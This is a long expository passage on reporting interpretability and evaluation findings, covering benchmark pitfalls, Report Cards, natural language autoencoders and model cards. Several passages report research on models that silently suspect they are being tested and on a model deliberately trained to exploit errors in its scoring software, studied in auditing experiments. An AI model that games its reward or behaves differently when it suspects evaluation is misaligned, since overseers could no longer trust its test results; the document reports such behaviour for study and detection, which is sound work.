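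A trade-off plot is more informative if it shows each fix as a curve over a range of steering strengths instead of a single point, because the one strength tested may be a bad choice. *Mind the Performance Gap* (2026) found that steering severely reduced capability, but acknowledges that a lower strength might have changed the behaviour with less loss of capability. It recommends that future work vary the strength to trace the full curve. Wu and colleagues drew such curves and found that, with every method, the model followed instructions less well as they increased the strength. At any given level of instruction-following, ReFT-r1 was the best method at including the target concept. An engineer can see this from the curves without deciding how much weight to give each quality.

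### Direction, scale, noise and empty cells

Even a well-chosen display can mislead if higher scores are better on some scales and worse on others. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, compared methods for finding circuits. Most columns in their main table show a distance, where lower is better, but the first shows an accuracy, where higher is better. An arrow in its heading marks the exception. One method scored 0.28 in the first column, worse than a random circuit's 0.44, and 0.02 in the second, the best result for that model. A reader who missed the arrow would think the method had beaten the random circuit in the first column. It is safer to make higher scores better in every column, for example by reporting "capability retained" instead of "capability lost", and to print "higher is better" once above the table.

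Scores in different units need a common scale before a team can chart them together or combine them into one score. A common method gives the worst option on each dimension 0 and the best 100, so each rescaled score depends on which other options are in the table. Suppose a team rescales the three fixes this way and uses weights of 0.55, 0.25 and 0.20. B wins with 56 points to A's 55. If the team then removes C, which nobody would choose, B's score for target effect drops from 20 to 0 and A wins by 55 to 45, even though the original scores and weights haven't changed.

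Fixed reference points avoid this problem. A natural choice is to let 0 stand for the unmodified model and 100 for a fault that has completely disappeared. Mueller and colleagues do something similar for the faithfulness of a circuit C:

f = (score of C − score of the empty circuit) ÷ (score of the full model − score of the empty circuit).

A value of 0 means that the circuit does no better than a model with every component switched off, and 1 means that it matches the full model. The scale has no upper limit because a circuit that leaves out harmful components can outperform the full model. A chart that cuts off values at 1 would hide these cases.

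Noise can also make a ranking meaningless. Suppose each score for the three fixes has a 95% interval of ±5 points, with independent errors. The interval for the difference between two scores is then ±7.1 points, so B's 5-point lead over C is uncertain on any single dimension. Averaging reduces the noise, so B's 5-point lead over C in the equal-weights composite is clearer, with an interval from 0.9 to 9.1. But B's 3.3-point lead over A has an interval from −0.7 to 7.4. With equal weights, the team can be fairly sure that B is better than C but can't tell whether it is better than A, and a table that gives scores to one decimal place without intervals would hide that uncertainty.

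Empty cells cause a different error, because an average over fewer cells is an average over an easier or harder test. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, report a competition that used the circuit benchmark. One entry combined several search methods and submitted results for 3 of the 11 combinations of model and task. Its average distance from the full model was 0.03. Another entry, which filtered out unstable connections, submitted results for 9 combinations and averaged 0.08, which looks much worse. On the 3 combinations that both attempted, the averages are 0.030 and 0.037. Most of the apparent gap comes from a single difficult case, with a distance of 0.45, that the first entry never attempted. (The averages are calculated from the published scores.)

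Researchers should average only over cells that all options share, never fill a gap with zero, and state why each empty cell is empty. Mueller and colleagues left some cells empty because a method took too long or needed too much memory on the larger models. They also skipped tasks that a model could barely do, since there is little point in looking for the mechanism of an ability the model lacks. An engineer with a large model should treat only the first kind of gap as a warning about the method, because the second kind results from the model's limited ability.

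### Benchmarks for sparse autoencoders

*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) scores more than 200 SAEs of seven designs on eight metrics. It plots each metric in its own panel against sparsity, the number of features active at once, with one line for each design. These small multiples suit the subject because many of the metrics depend strongly on sparsity. A researcher who compared two SAEs at different sparsities might credit the design with a difference that sparsity caused.

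Researchers had mostly judged SAEs by the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction, which are both proxy metrics. Karvonen and colleagues found that gains on these proxies did not reliably carry over to the other metrics. With fewer than 100 active features, a design called Matryoshka ranked only fifth of seven on the proxy trade-off. In the usual range of 40 to 200 active features, it came first on five of the eight metrics, including several that test whether an SAE keeps separate concepts apart. They describe the wider set of metrics as closer to practical performance, but most of them are also proxies. The most practical one measures whether an SAE can help remove a model's knowledge of biology without harming its other knowledge. Simpler methods beat SAEs on several of the tasks.

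Karvonen and colleagues rejected a single combined score because users have different priorities and the metrics differ in scale and noise, so any weights would be arbitrary. No level of sparsity was best for every metric, though 50 to 150 active features was a reasonable compromise.

A year later, Chanin (2026), one of the benchmark's developers, found in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* that some of its metrics were unreliable. Chanin ran each evaluation five times on the same SAE with different random seeds, so any difference between runs was noise. If s is the standard deviation of the runs, two single scores have to differ by about 3.93s before the difference is reliable at the 95% level.

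| Metric | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting concepts with five features, on 113 datasets | 0.800 | 0.008 |
| Automated interpretability (a language model labels features and predicts when they are active) | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| Spurious correlation removal, 10 features removed | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| Targeted probe perturbation, 50 features removed | 0.094 | 0.083 |

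Targeted probe perturbation tests whether removing the features of one concept leaves others alone. Its smallest reliable difference is nearly as large as the score itself. Spurious correlation removal tests whether researchers can correct a biased classifier by removing SAE features, such as gender features from a classifier of professions. Chanin also tested this metric on artificial data with known correct features, where a perfect dictionary scored lower than 11 of 35 trained SAEs. When the test removed 50 or more features, better SAEs tended to get lower scores. He recommends abandoning both metrics. This weakens the case for Matryoshka, since these are two of the five metrics on which it came first.

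The other metrics were more reliable but often couldn't separate similar SAEs. Chanin trained four variants of one design, using three random seeds for each. Only 7 of 34 metrics showed a difference between variants that he could confidently distinguish from chance, and 4 of those 7 measured reconstruction. On several of the other metrics, each seed produced a different winner. The metrics ranked these variants almost independently, with an average correlation of 0.08, compared with 0.44 when the SAEs were very different. A heat map of such results would appear to show clear strengths and weaknesses, but the pattern would be mostly noise. Most of the audit's tests used one language model, so the exact figures may differ for others.

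*CE-Bench* (2025) is another attempt at a more reliable benchmark for SAE interpretability. For now, a researcher choosing between two similar SAEs should run each metric several times and leave out any that can't reliably detect a gap as small as the one she is looking for.

### Benchmarks for steering

Wu and colleagues plotted their comparison with concept detection on one axis and steering on the other, so readers can quickly see that a method can be good at one and poor at the other. Below are some of the averages from that comparison, along with results for fine-tuning methods that they tested only on steering.

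| Method | Detection (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT, an economical form of fine-tuning | not tested | 0.741 |
| Full fine-tuning | not tested | 0.676, smaller model only |
| ReFT-r1, a direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between average activations with and without the concept | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE | 0.695 | 0.165 |

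An engineer who wants to steer a model should try a prompt first, and one who wants to detect a concept can use a simple difference of averages. Full fine-tuning trails prompting by about 0.04 on the smaller of the two models, where prompting averaged 0.715. Wu and colleagues did not test full fine-tuning on the larger model, so the table's empty cells again make the gap look larger than it is, at 0.22.

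The result for SAEs depended partly on how researchers chose and labelled the features. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, labelled features with tags from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. They kept only the best matches and set the steering strength separately for each feature. SAEs then scored close to LoRA, another form of fine-tuning, though still below prompting. The comparison isn't quite fair, because LoRA's score came from the original benchmark with the original labels. Prompting also improved with the new labels, so LoRA might have too. Jørgensen and Hansen don't recommend SAE steering for products, because they regard it as a kind of controlled damage to the model.

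Later benchmarks measure side effects more broadly. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) reports that recent methods, including A-PSR, beat prompting on the overall and concept scores from AxBench. When the comparison includes a wider range of side effects, no activation steering method dominates prompting. Some of these methods may still be on the frontier, so a reader who cares a great deal about the target effect could reasonably choose one. The new benchmark also combines the side effects into a composite, so an engineer should look up the results for the particular abilities her product needs.

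### Benchmarks for circuits

Mueller and colleagues noticed that researchers used the word faithfulness for two different goals and split it into two metrics. Both use the value f defined above, measured for circuits of many sizes, where k is the share of the model's connections in the circuit:

performance ratio = average of f over all k (higher is better)

distance from the model = average of |1 − f| over all k (0 is best).

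If f is 1 at every size, the performance ratio is 1 and the distance is 0. Raising f to 1.5 at every size raises the ratio to 1.5, which looks better, but it also raises the distance to 0.5, which is worse. Which metric to use depends on the reader's purpose. An engineer who wants to find the components that help a model do a task needs the ratio, while one who wants to explain a fault needs the distance, because it also accounts for components that make the output worse. A single score that combined the two would not serve either engineer.

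A second part of the benchmark tested whether methods can find where a model represents a particular concept. SAE features did no better than the model's neurons. This result is useful for choosing a method, but none of the benchmark's scores measure whether a located component can be used to repair the model.

The benchmark's leaderboards are still its main legacy. In the competition that Arad and colleagues describe, four teams submitted ten methods. Combining several search methods gave some of the best results, as did removing connections whose effect changed direction between samples. *CircuitKIT* (2026) combines circuit search, evaluation and later interventions in one toolkit that engineers can use on their own data, not just the leaderboard's fixed datasets. The usual search methods need pairs of prompts that differ in a controlled way. These pairs are hard to write, so researchers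 have largely kept to a few standard tasks.

*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) proposes a benchmark for the next step, in which an AI agent explains what the components of a circuit do and how they work together. *Certified Circuits* (2026) addresses stability, which neither of the leaderboard's two circuit metrics measures. It aims to guarantee that a circuit stays the same under limited changes to the dataset. If a report gives a circuit's faithfulness but not its stability, its table should include a stability column marked "not measured".

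## Written reports and numerical scores compared

Two customer-support assistants can each make 20 unsupported statements in 500 conversations but need different fixes. One might invent delivery dates, while the other agrees with any customer who claims an employee promised a refund. A table of scores won't show this difference unless someone decided beforehand to count the two errors separately. A researcher who reads the conversations will probably notice it quickly and can describe it in a sentence.

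Numerical scores are more useful once a team knows what to count. The team can rerun the test every night, calculate the change since last month, which it couldn't do with written reports, and have software alert it when the count exceeds a set limit, such as 30. Another team can recompute the count and its margin of error. But in a written report, a researcher can explain the conditions under which a fix works, which kinds of error remain, and what she found that nobody had thought to measure.

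### The argument against relying on metrics

*Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI* (Thomas and Uminsky, 2020) starts from Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The economist Charles Goodhart proposed an early form of it in 1975. Central banks had targeted monetary quantities that used to move with inflation, and in most cases the relationship broke down. Training a neural network means optimizing a measure, so Thomas and Uminsky expect AI to make the problem worse.

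A metric is usually a proxy for something else. In one study, researchers looked for the entries in medical records that best predicted a stroke and found that these included accidental injuries and benign breast lumps. The records showed only who had seen a doctor and been diagnosed with a stroke, so their model had largely identified people who use a lot of healthcare. Sparsity and reconstruction, the usual scores for SAEs, are proxies too.

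People also game metrics. When England set targets for waiting times in emergency departments, some hospitals cancelled operations to free up staff, kept patients waiting in ambulances, or put stretchers in hallways and counted them as beds. Official figures showed that 90% of patients were seen within four hours, but in a survey only 69% said they were. Metrics also lead people to focus on the short term. The bank Wells Fargo pushed its staff so hard to sell each customer more products that they opened 3.5 million fraudulent accounts.

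Thomas and Uminsky recommend using several metrics, combining them with qualitative accounts, and involving the people whom the system affects. Their evidence for the harm is much stronger than their evidence for these remedies. The hospital example partly supports using numbers, because a second number, from the patient survey, exposed the problem with the first. For qualitative accounts, they rely mainly on an argument by the data scientist Chris Wiggins, who points out that nobody can know in advance everything users will experience, or which metrics would capture it. This is a good reason to read transcripts before choosing what to count, but it doesn't show that prose is a reliable way to report the result.

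### The faults of prose

Prose can be so vague that almost any result would fit it. One machine-written summary says a model has "a solid understanding of Newton's laws" and then mentions that it misunderstands the third. An engineer can't tell from this how often the model gets physics questions wrong.

A writer also chooses which examples to report. If 20 errors remain after a fix, she may describe the three most vivid ones, and her readers cannot tell whether the other 17 are similar. A language model can write as confidently about one answer as about a thousand, so the fluency of a summary is not evidence that it is true.

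*Behavioral Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2025) gives each model a radar chart and a written account of its "character". A language model wrote each account from the scores, a personality type, and a selection of comments on the answers. By Blackwell's theorem, such an account can't be more useful to an ideal reader than the material it came from. It may still help a hurried reader, but it can report an unexpected finding only if one of the selected comments already mentioned it.

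### Report Cards

In *Report Cards*, Yang, Cui and colleagues (2024) had a language model write reports and then scored them. Each Report Card has about ten short entries on how one model performs in one subject, such as high-school physics.

The writer, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, received 40 questions with the model's answers, eight at a time. It drafted a card from the first eight. For each later batch, it summarized the answers and added the summary to the card, or merged the two if the text would otherwise exceed a length limit. For most subjects, this worked better than giving the writer all the answers at once, which tended to produce summaries that were too general and missed finer points.

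Yang and colleagues measured distinguishing power, which they call specificity, by giving another language model two cards and two models' answers to the same three questions. This "guesser" had to match the answers to the cards, so random guessing would score 0.5. They compared the cards with two alternatives. One gave the guesser up to four sample answers from each model instead of a card. The other was a rule that ignored all descriptions and attributed the better set of answers to the model with the higher overall score. The table starts with the subject in which the cards most outperformed sample answers.

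| Subject | Report Cards | Sample answers | Backing the stronger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics (high school) | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| Chemistry (high school) | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| Mathematics (college) | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Mathematics (high school) | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Machine learning | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| World history (high school) | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Biology (high school) | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
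| Chinese grammar | 0.78 | 0.82 | not available |
| Risk: preferring immediate reward | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| Risk: accepting changes to its values | 0.74 | 0.90 | 0.56 |

On the seven exam subjects, the cards average 0.69 and the simple rule 0.67, so a card of several hundred words helped the guesser only slightly more than knowing which model was stronger (though the rule also requires an answer key). On the risk questions, where a model's behaviour doesn't depend on its ability, the cards were much more useful than the rule, but sample answers were more useful than the cards.

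Yang and colleagues suspected that sample answers did best there because they revealed verbal habits, such as "As an AI language model", which the cards were meant to leave out. To test this, they removed the style from the answers. For the exam subjects, they had GPT-4 Turbo paraphrase them. Paraphrasing wasn't enough for the risk questions, so they deleted the reasoning from each answer and kept only the chosen option. The cards then did best, and the sample answers lost more accuracy than the cards did. This supports their explanation, but deleting the reasoning also removes substance, such as a model's grounds for refusing, so the test can't show how much of the sample answers' advantage on risk questions came from style alone.

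The result also depended on the reader. In a smaller test on four subjects, Llama-3.1-405B averaged 0.78 as the guesser, while Llama-3-8B averaged 0.45, below the 0.5 expected from random guessing. Cards written as lists of points averaged 0.69, compared with 0.63 for single paragraphs.

The next test was whether the cards agreed with measured rankings. Yang and colleagues used Elo ratings, which come from chess. Every model starts at 1,200 points, and after each comparison

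new rating = old rating + 32 × (result − expected result)

expected result = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − own rating) ÷ 400)).

The result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. If two models have equal ratings, each has an expected result of 0.5, so the winner gains 16 points and the other loses 16. For the exam subjects, the first set of ratings came from questions that one model answered correctly and the other did not. For the second set, a judge model read two cards at a time and chose the better model.

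Ratings from the cards matched the measured ratings more closely than ratings from sample answers or the general ratings from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on models' answers. The card ratings also needed only 2 comparisons for each pair of models instead of 120. Yang and colleagues call the agreement between card ratings and measured ratings faithfulness, but it is a weak form of faithfulness, because cards with praise for strong models and criticism of weak ones would produce the right ranking even if every detail in them were false.

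Eighteen volunteers rated excerpts for relevance, informativeness and clarity, and the averages were above 4 out of 5. A language model had picked the excerpts to suit the question, which partly explains the high scores for relevance. The volunteers did not use the cards to decide anything. When Llama 3.1 70B rated the same excerpts, its scores correlated with the volunteers' at 0.40 or less, and at 0.16 or less for clarity. Newer models may agree better with people, but a team would have to check this before replacing its human readers.

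### Successors that tie sentences to evidence

A Report Card doesn't show which answers each entry is based on. *EvalTree* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) arranges a benchmark's questions in a tree of capabilities, each described in words and linked to the questions that test it. The weak branches form the model's "weakness profile", and an engineer who doubts an entry can read the questions behind it. On two benchmarks, EvalTree identified weaknesses more precisely and completely than rival methods did. Training data collected to address those weaknesses also improved the model more than data collected in other ways. This improvement is better evidence of usefulness than a guessing game, because the researchers used the descriptions to decide which data to collect.

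Other successors describe differences between two models. *VERBA* (2025) has a language model explain in words where two classifiers disagree, based on a sample of their inputs and outputs. *BehaviorBox* (2025) looks for much finer differences between language models. It found, for example, that OLMo models were better than Llama models of the same size at predicting some separators, such as semicolons. It then used significance tests to check whether certain strings also appeared at different rates in text the models wrote.

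*Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) applies such a test to every sentence. One language model reads texts from two models and proposes differences between them. Another receives one proposed difference and one new text, without knowing which model wrote the text, and rates from 0 to 100 how well the text fits the difference. The researchers then calculate the AUC, the probability that a random text from one model gets a higher rating than a random text from the other. An AUC of 0.5 means the difference is useless for telling the models apart, and 1 means it separates them perfectly. An engineer could use this procedure to compare the support assistant before and after suppressing direction R and look for side effects that no benchmark covers.

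### What subject experts wanted

Most of the readers in these tests were language models. For *Are Metrics Enough?* (2022), Suh, Appleby and colleagues interviewed seven data scientists and six subject experts at a large pharmaceutical company. The experts worked in areas such as drug safety, quality assurance and finance, and used models that predict a quantity.

The median data scientist brought up metrics 11 times, compared with 3.5 times for the median expert. One expert, describing how people react to a score, asked, "What's the top score, what's the bottom score?" She also said many users would be too embarrassed to admit they hadn't understood a presentation. Data scientists used "value" to mean a number, while experts used it to mean what the model was worth to their work.

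Suh and colleagues identified seven problems of communication and derived nine guidelines from them, which they sorted into three groups.

| Problem | Guidelines |
|---|---|
| Experts can't relate metrics and charts to their own aims | Annotate each chart with its message; compare the model with current practice and a simple baseline; show what a summary metric means for individual cases |
| Experts don't learn enough about a model's weaknesses | Point out outliers and explain them; describe the data and how the team prepared them; state limitations, especially if the model is to replace an existing method |
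| Experts feel lost and don't ask | Start slowly and offer to speed up; hand out definitions beforehand; show realistic uses connected to the experts' goals |

About six months later, four of the experts returned for two presentations. In the first, about cars' fuel consumption, they saw a table of metrics. In the second, about house prices, the researchers followed the guidelines and added explanations and charts. The experts then rated the additions from 1 to 7. Among the explanations, examples in which the new model did worse than the old one scored highest, at 6.75. Among the charts, a heat map of errors scored 7.0, but a bar chart of errors scored only 2.75 because the two models looked nearly the same on it.

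This is encouraging but weak evidence. The study had only four participants, and the improved presentation always came second and used different data. The new model was also better overall in both cases, so the study can't show whether the guidelines help people reject a bad model. Still, the experts wanted to know what the numbers meant for their work, and one said that without a description of the data, "they're just numbers." They didn't ask for prose in place of the numbers.

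Suh and colleagues advise leaving out a chart like the one the experts disliked, but the similarity that chart showed may still be worth reporting. A sentence such as "Both models make errors of about the same size" would give readers that information without making them search for a difference.

### Scoring the labels of features

Interpretability researchers use machine-written prose to describe a model's internals as well as its behaviour. For example, one language model writes a label for an SAE feature. Researchers then score the label by how accurately a second model, given only the label, predicts which new texts will activate the feature.

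The score depends heavily on the texts chosen for comparison. Suppose a feature is active only on refund requests, and the score is the average of the share of active texts that the second model correctly identifies and the share of inactive texts that it correctly leaves out. The following invented figures compare two candidate labels.

| Label | Active texts caught | Random texts wrongly flagged | Score against random texts | Other complaints wrongly flagged | Score against other complaints |
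|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Refund requests" | 90% | 4% | 93% | 15% | 87.5% |
| "Customer complaints" | 95% | 8% | 93.5% | 94% | 50.5% |

The vaguer label scores higher when the comparison texts are random. Researchers can see that it is too broad only when they test it on near misses. A report that gives a label's score should therefore state which texts the researchers used for comparison. Even a high score is evidence only of an association, because it doesn't measure what the feature does to the output.

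### Natural language autoencoders

A list of labelled features can describe an activation only in terms of concepts in the SAE's dictionary. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a method from Anthropic that uses free text instead. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two language models. The verbalizer receives an activation and writes a description of it. The reconstructor receives only the description and tries to recreate the activation. The researchers train both to reduce the error:

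error = average squared distance between the original and the reconstructed activation

share of variance explained = 1 − error ÷ (average squared distance between an activation and the mean activation).

A share of 0 is no better than always guessing the mean, and 1 is a perfect reconstruction.

Both models begin as copies of the model under study, although the reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one that produced the activation. At first the verbalizer writes nonsense, because it has never received an activation as input. The researchers therefore fine-tune both models on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of texts, which brings the share to between 0.3 and 0.4. Reinforcement learning then rewards the verbalizer for descriptions from which the reconstructor can recover the activation, whether or not they are true, and the share rises to between 0.6 and 0.8. A penalty for drifting too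 far from the starting point helps keep the text readable.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used NLAs in the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, and used other methods to check what they read. The table includes one later experiment, on rhyme.

| What the descriptions suggested | Independent check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| An early version answered an English message in Russian because it took the user for a native Russian speaker | Search of the training data | They found prompts translated into English whose answers were still in the original language |
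| The model calculated 491 itself, then relied on that answer when a rigged tool returned 492 | Attribution graphs, which estimate how SAE features affect an output | The model drew more on its own answer than on the tool's |
| While writing a couplet, the model planned to rhyme with "rabbit" | They changed the description to "mouse" and steered the model with the difference between the two reconstructions | The rhyme changed about half the time |

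The Russian case is the most useful to an engineer because it led to specific training data that she could correct. It is also a strong argument for prose, because Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found it hard to imagine what they could have asked a question-answering tool to learn the same thing.

They also looked for signs that Opus 4.6 suspected a test without saying so. They took 50 random tokens from each transcript and flagged the transcript if the description of any of them referred to an evaluation. They flagged more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and in 7 of those 10 the model never voiced a suspicion. They flagged 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions, and both were conversations about designing evaluations.

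The share of flagged transcripts generally moved as expected when the researchers made test prompts more realistic or steered the model towards or away from the idea of being tested. But the rule is sensitive to error because it flags a transcript if just one of 50 descriptions mentions a test. If 0.1% of descriptions mentioned a test by mistake, and did so independently, these errors alone would flag about 5% of transcripts. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the measure only to compare conditions, not to estimate how strongly the model believes it is being tested.

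In another experiment, AI agents audited a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had secretly trained to exploit known errors in the software that scored its answers. Agents with an NLA could identify this root cause without access to the training data, while SAEs did not reliably help. The NLA did not help agents who could search the right training documents, and it did not significantly increase the number of odd behaviours they found. The NLA also had to be trained on a suitable layer, since one trained on a later layer did not reveal the root cause.

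The descriptions contain many invented details. For a text about Korean history, one description named a historical source the text never mentioned. Claims about the general theme were more often correct than claims about names or quotations, and claims that recurred at several tokens were more reliable than isolated ones. Researchers found this pattern in claims about the input, which they can check against the text. They can't check claims about what the model "suspects" this way, so they don't know whether the pattern holds for those.

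Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that false claims stayed roughly as frequent during training, while the quality of the writing declined. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found that standard training made descriptions more useful for predicting behaviour but also added unsupported details. The two groups studied different models and used different measures, so their results may not conflict. Lek and colleagues kept most of the benefit and limited the increase in false details by training for descriptions that distinguish between distributions of activations rather than recreate a single activation.

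A more basic objection is that reconstruction tests the wrong thing. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that a text can contain enough information to identify an activation and still describe it wrongly, just as "the man with the umbrella" can direct you to the right person even if he is carrying a walking stick. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites evidence from Chalnev, who independently developed a similar method. Chalnev's descriptions picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, yet simple probes classified the same activations better.

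Report Cards have the same weakness, since a guesser can match a card to a model even if the card is inaccurate. Testing individual claims helps only partly. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) proposes reversing one claim at a time and measuring how much worse the reconstruction becomes, but a reconstruction can depend on a claim's wording even when the claim is false. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted claims, removing true ones did more damage on average than removing false ones, but the effect was too noisy to verify a single claim.

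Anyone can read the text that a natural language autoencoder (NLA) produces, but someone still has to find out which parts are correct. An engineer may forget this more easily with a fluent paragraph than with a list of numbers. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders*, a post for general readers, claims that the method "does speak for itself", unlike earlier tools whose results trained researchers had to interpret. That is true only of reading the text. Because the text still needs checking, NLAs are better suited to suggesting explanations than to confirming them. They also take a lot of computation, at around 500 tokens of text for each activation, so a team can't use them to monitor everything a model does.

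### Writing sentences that evidence can refute

A researcher can combine the two forms by using prose to discover and explain findings, and numbers or specific cases to test each sentence of that prose. The procedure below draws on EvalTree's links and the tests of proposed side effects, but nobody has evaluated it as a whole.

1. Read a random sample of the model's outputs before looking at any scores, and write down whatever seems unusual.
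2. Split the notes into sentences that each make one claim.
3. Beside each sentence, write the count or case that would show it to be false. If there isn't one, rewrite the sentence or delete it.
4. Test the claim on new cases, with a rater who doesn't know which version of the model produced them.
5. Allow for the number of claims tested.
6. Print the result and a link to the cases beside each surviving sentence, and report how many others failed.

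For the support assistant with direction R suppressed, the third and fourth steps might look like this (the new figures are again invented).

| Draft sentence | What could refute it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| "The assistant is much better at refunds." | Nothing, until she defines "better" | She writes, "Unsupported statements about refunds fell from 60 to 20 in 500 conversations." |
| "It often gives in when a customer claims that an employee promised a refund." | Similar rates in 100 new conversations with such a claim and 100 without | It wrongly agrees in 31 and 4, so she keeps the sentence and adds the counts |
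| "It refuses more often when a customer is angry." | Similar rates for 50 questions in a calm and an angry wording | It refuses 5 and 6, so she deletes the sentence |
| "It never promises a date for the money." | One conversation in which it does | She finds one in 120 and reports that number instead |

One example can refute a claim that something never happens, but it takes more than one to show that it happens often. A claim that it "sometimes" happens is nearly impossible to refute, so researchers should report the rate instead when they have it.

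The fifth step matters because a language model can propose dozens of plausible sentences. If 20 of them are false and she tests each at the 5% level, on average one will pass by chance. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* uses the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false claims among those that pass. She sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the kth p-value is at most k × 0.05 ÷ m, and keeps the first k claims. With five p-values of 0.001, 0.012, 0.025, 0.045 and 0.30, the limits are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05. She keeps three claims, whereas a 5% threshold for each would keep four.

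A sentence that passes can become a regular test. The team could rerun the 100 conversations about promised refunds after each update and plot how many times the assistant gives in. If the team starts training the assistant to lower that count, the count may become a less reliable measure (Goodhart's law), so somebody should read a fresh sample to check whether the assistant now gives in some other way.

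Some observations are worth reporting before anyone can test them. The researcher can list these separately as untested, each with the transcript that suggested it and the check she would run next. The idea that Opus 4.6 inferred its user was a Russian speaker would have belonged on such a list until the team found the faulty training data.

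## Standard documents and where findings fit in them

An engineer deciding whether to use a model will probably open its standard documentation before looking for a separate report on one finding. If the documentation doesn't mention the finding, she may never hear of it. But researchers designed the usual forms to describe models, methods or test scores, so a finding like the one about direction R, which reduced the support assistant's unsupported statements about refunds, fits only partly into any of them.

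### Model cards

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell et al., 2018) proposed that developers release a short, structured document with every model. Until then, people had compared models mainly by metrics such as precision and recall on a whole test set, according to *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022). An overall figure can hide poor results for one group of users, so a model card breaks the results down by group and condition. The 2018 paper includes two finished cards as examples, one for a smile detector and one for a toxic comment detector.

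A model card has nine sections. The last column of the table shows where the parts of the refund finding could go.

| Section | Usual content | Possible entry from the refund finding |
|---|---|---|
| Model details | Developer, date, version, licence, contact | The version the researcher tested, with a link to her report |
| Intended use | Main uses and users; uses that are out of scope | A warning not to rely on the assistant when a customer mentions an earlier promise |
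| Factors | Groups and conditions that affect performance | "Customer claims that an employee promised a refund" |
| Metrics | Performance measures and decision thresholds | Share of conversations with an unsupported statement |
| Evaluation data | Datasets behind the results | The 500 refund conversations |
| Training data | The same details, or at least how the data are distributed | Training examples, if the researcher has traced the fault to any |
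| Quantitative analyses | Results for each factor | 31 wrong agreements in 100 conversations with such a claim, 4 in 100 without |
| Ethical considerations | Risks, harms and mitigations, among others | Suppressing R, as a mitigation |
| Caveats and recommendations | Anything not covered elsewhere | The recommended action and its side effects |

A model card has no field for a comparison with a simpler fix, the assumption behind a causal claim, or the change that would make the result obsolete. The researcher can put all three under "Caveats and Recommendations", but a reader who wants to know whether a revised prompt would work as well then has to search the card's last section. It is better to put the recommended action and one number in that section and link to the full report.

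*"Model Cards for Model Reporting" in 2024* (2024) repeats a concern that model cards suit practitioners and regulators better than the people affected by a model's outputs. Many practitioners have trouble with model cards too, so the format's shortcomings matter even for a finding addressed to engineers.

### Interactive model cards

In *Interactive Model Cards*, Crisan, Drouhard and colleagues (2022) studied whether people without formal training in machine learning could use a standard model card, and whether an interactive one would help. They first showed mock-ups to 10 experts in ethics, language processing and related fields. All 10 doubted that people without that training would understand the standard card or know how to act on it. The researchers then built a working prototype and tested it with 20 analysts who used machine learning models in their jobs.

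The prototype described a model that classifies sentences as positive or negative. Analysts could type in their own sentences, upload data or define a subgroup, and the charts of the model's performance would update. They could also dispute a prediction. A warning appeared when a subgroup was too small to give reliable results.

With the standard card, almost half of the analysts could not correctly say what the model did. Four took it for a general text classifier, and one thought the training dataset was the model. Three of those who answered correctly were not confident. After seeing the interactive card, 18 of 20 found it easier to read and understand, and 15 said they would use it in their daily work.

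The comparison was biased towards the interactive card because the analysts always saw it second, after a demonstration, when they had already spent time on the same model. It also had a clearer layout, simpler language and everything on one page, so we can't tell from the study how much of the benefit came from interaction. Crisan and colleagues believe that interaction helped mainly because they had designed the rest of the card carefully, and they point out that a static card could include many of the same improvements. A researcher can therefore copy the easiest ones, such as a plain first sentence about what the model does, which could help readers like the analyst who would have lost patience after 30 to 40 seconds of searching.

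One expert thought the model did well on a subgroup, then changed their mind after noticing how few examples were in the subgroup. Researchers should therefore print the count next to the percentage.

The analysts found little use for the sections on ethics and unintended uses. Only four thought the prototype's examples about sensitive groups could start a discussion, and one asked how anyone would know which uses were unintended. An interpretability finding could make these sections more specific. For example, "the assistant tends to agree when a customer claims an earlier promise" gives a reader something to test, unlike "the assistant may produce inaccurate answers".

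The prototype also exposed a problem that any modified model will have. Its example was a sentiment model, fine-tuned from a smaller model that had been distilled from a general language model. Crisan and colleagues found it unclear how much the card should include about the two earlier models. Similarly, once a company suppresses direction R, the figures on the assistant's old card no longer describe what customers use. The simplest solution is probably a new card for the modified assistant, with a link to the old one.

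An interactive card for this finding could let an engineer type a customer's message and compare the replies with and without suppression. She might then judge the fix by the few messages she tried, so the results for all 500 conversations should stay visible beside them. One of the experts similarly worried that interaction makes a card more subjective, and wanted the interactive parts to look different from the standard ones.

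### Saliency Cards describe a method

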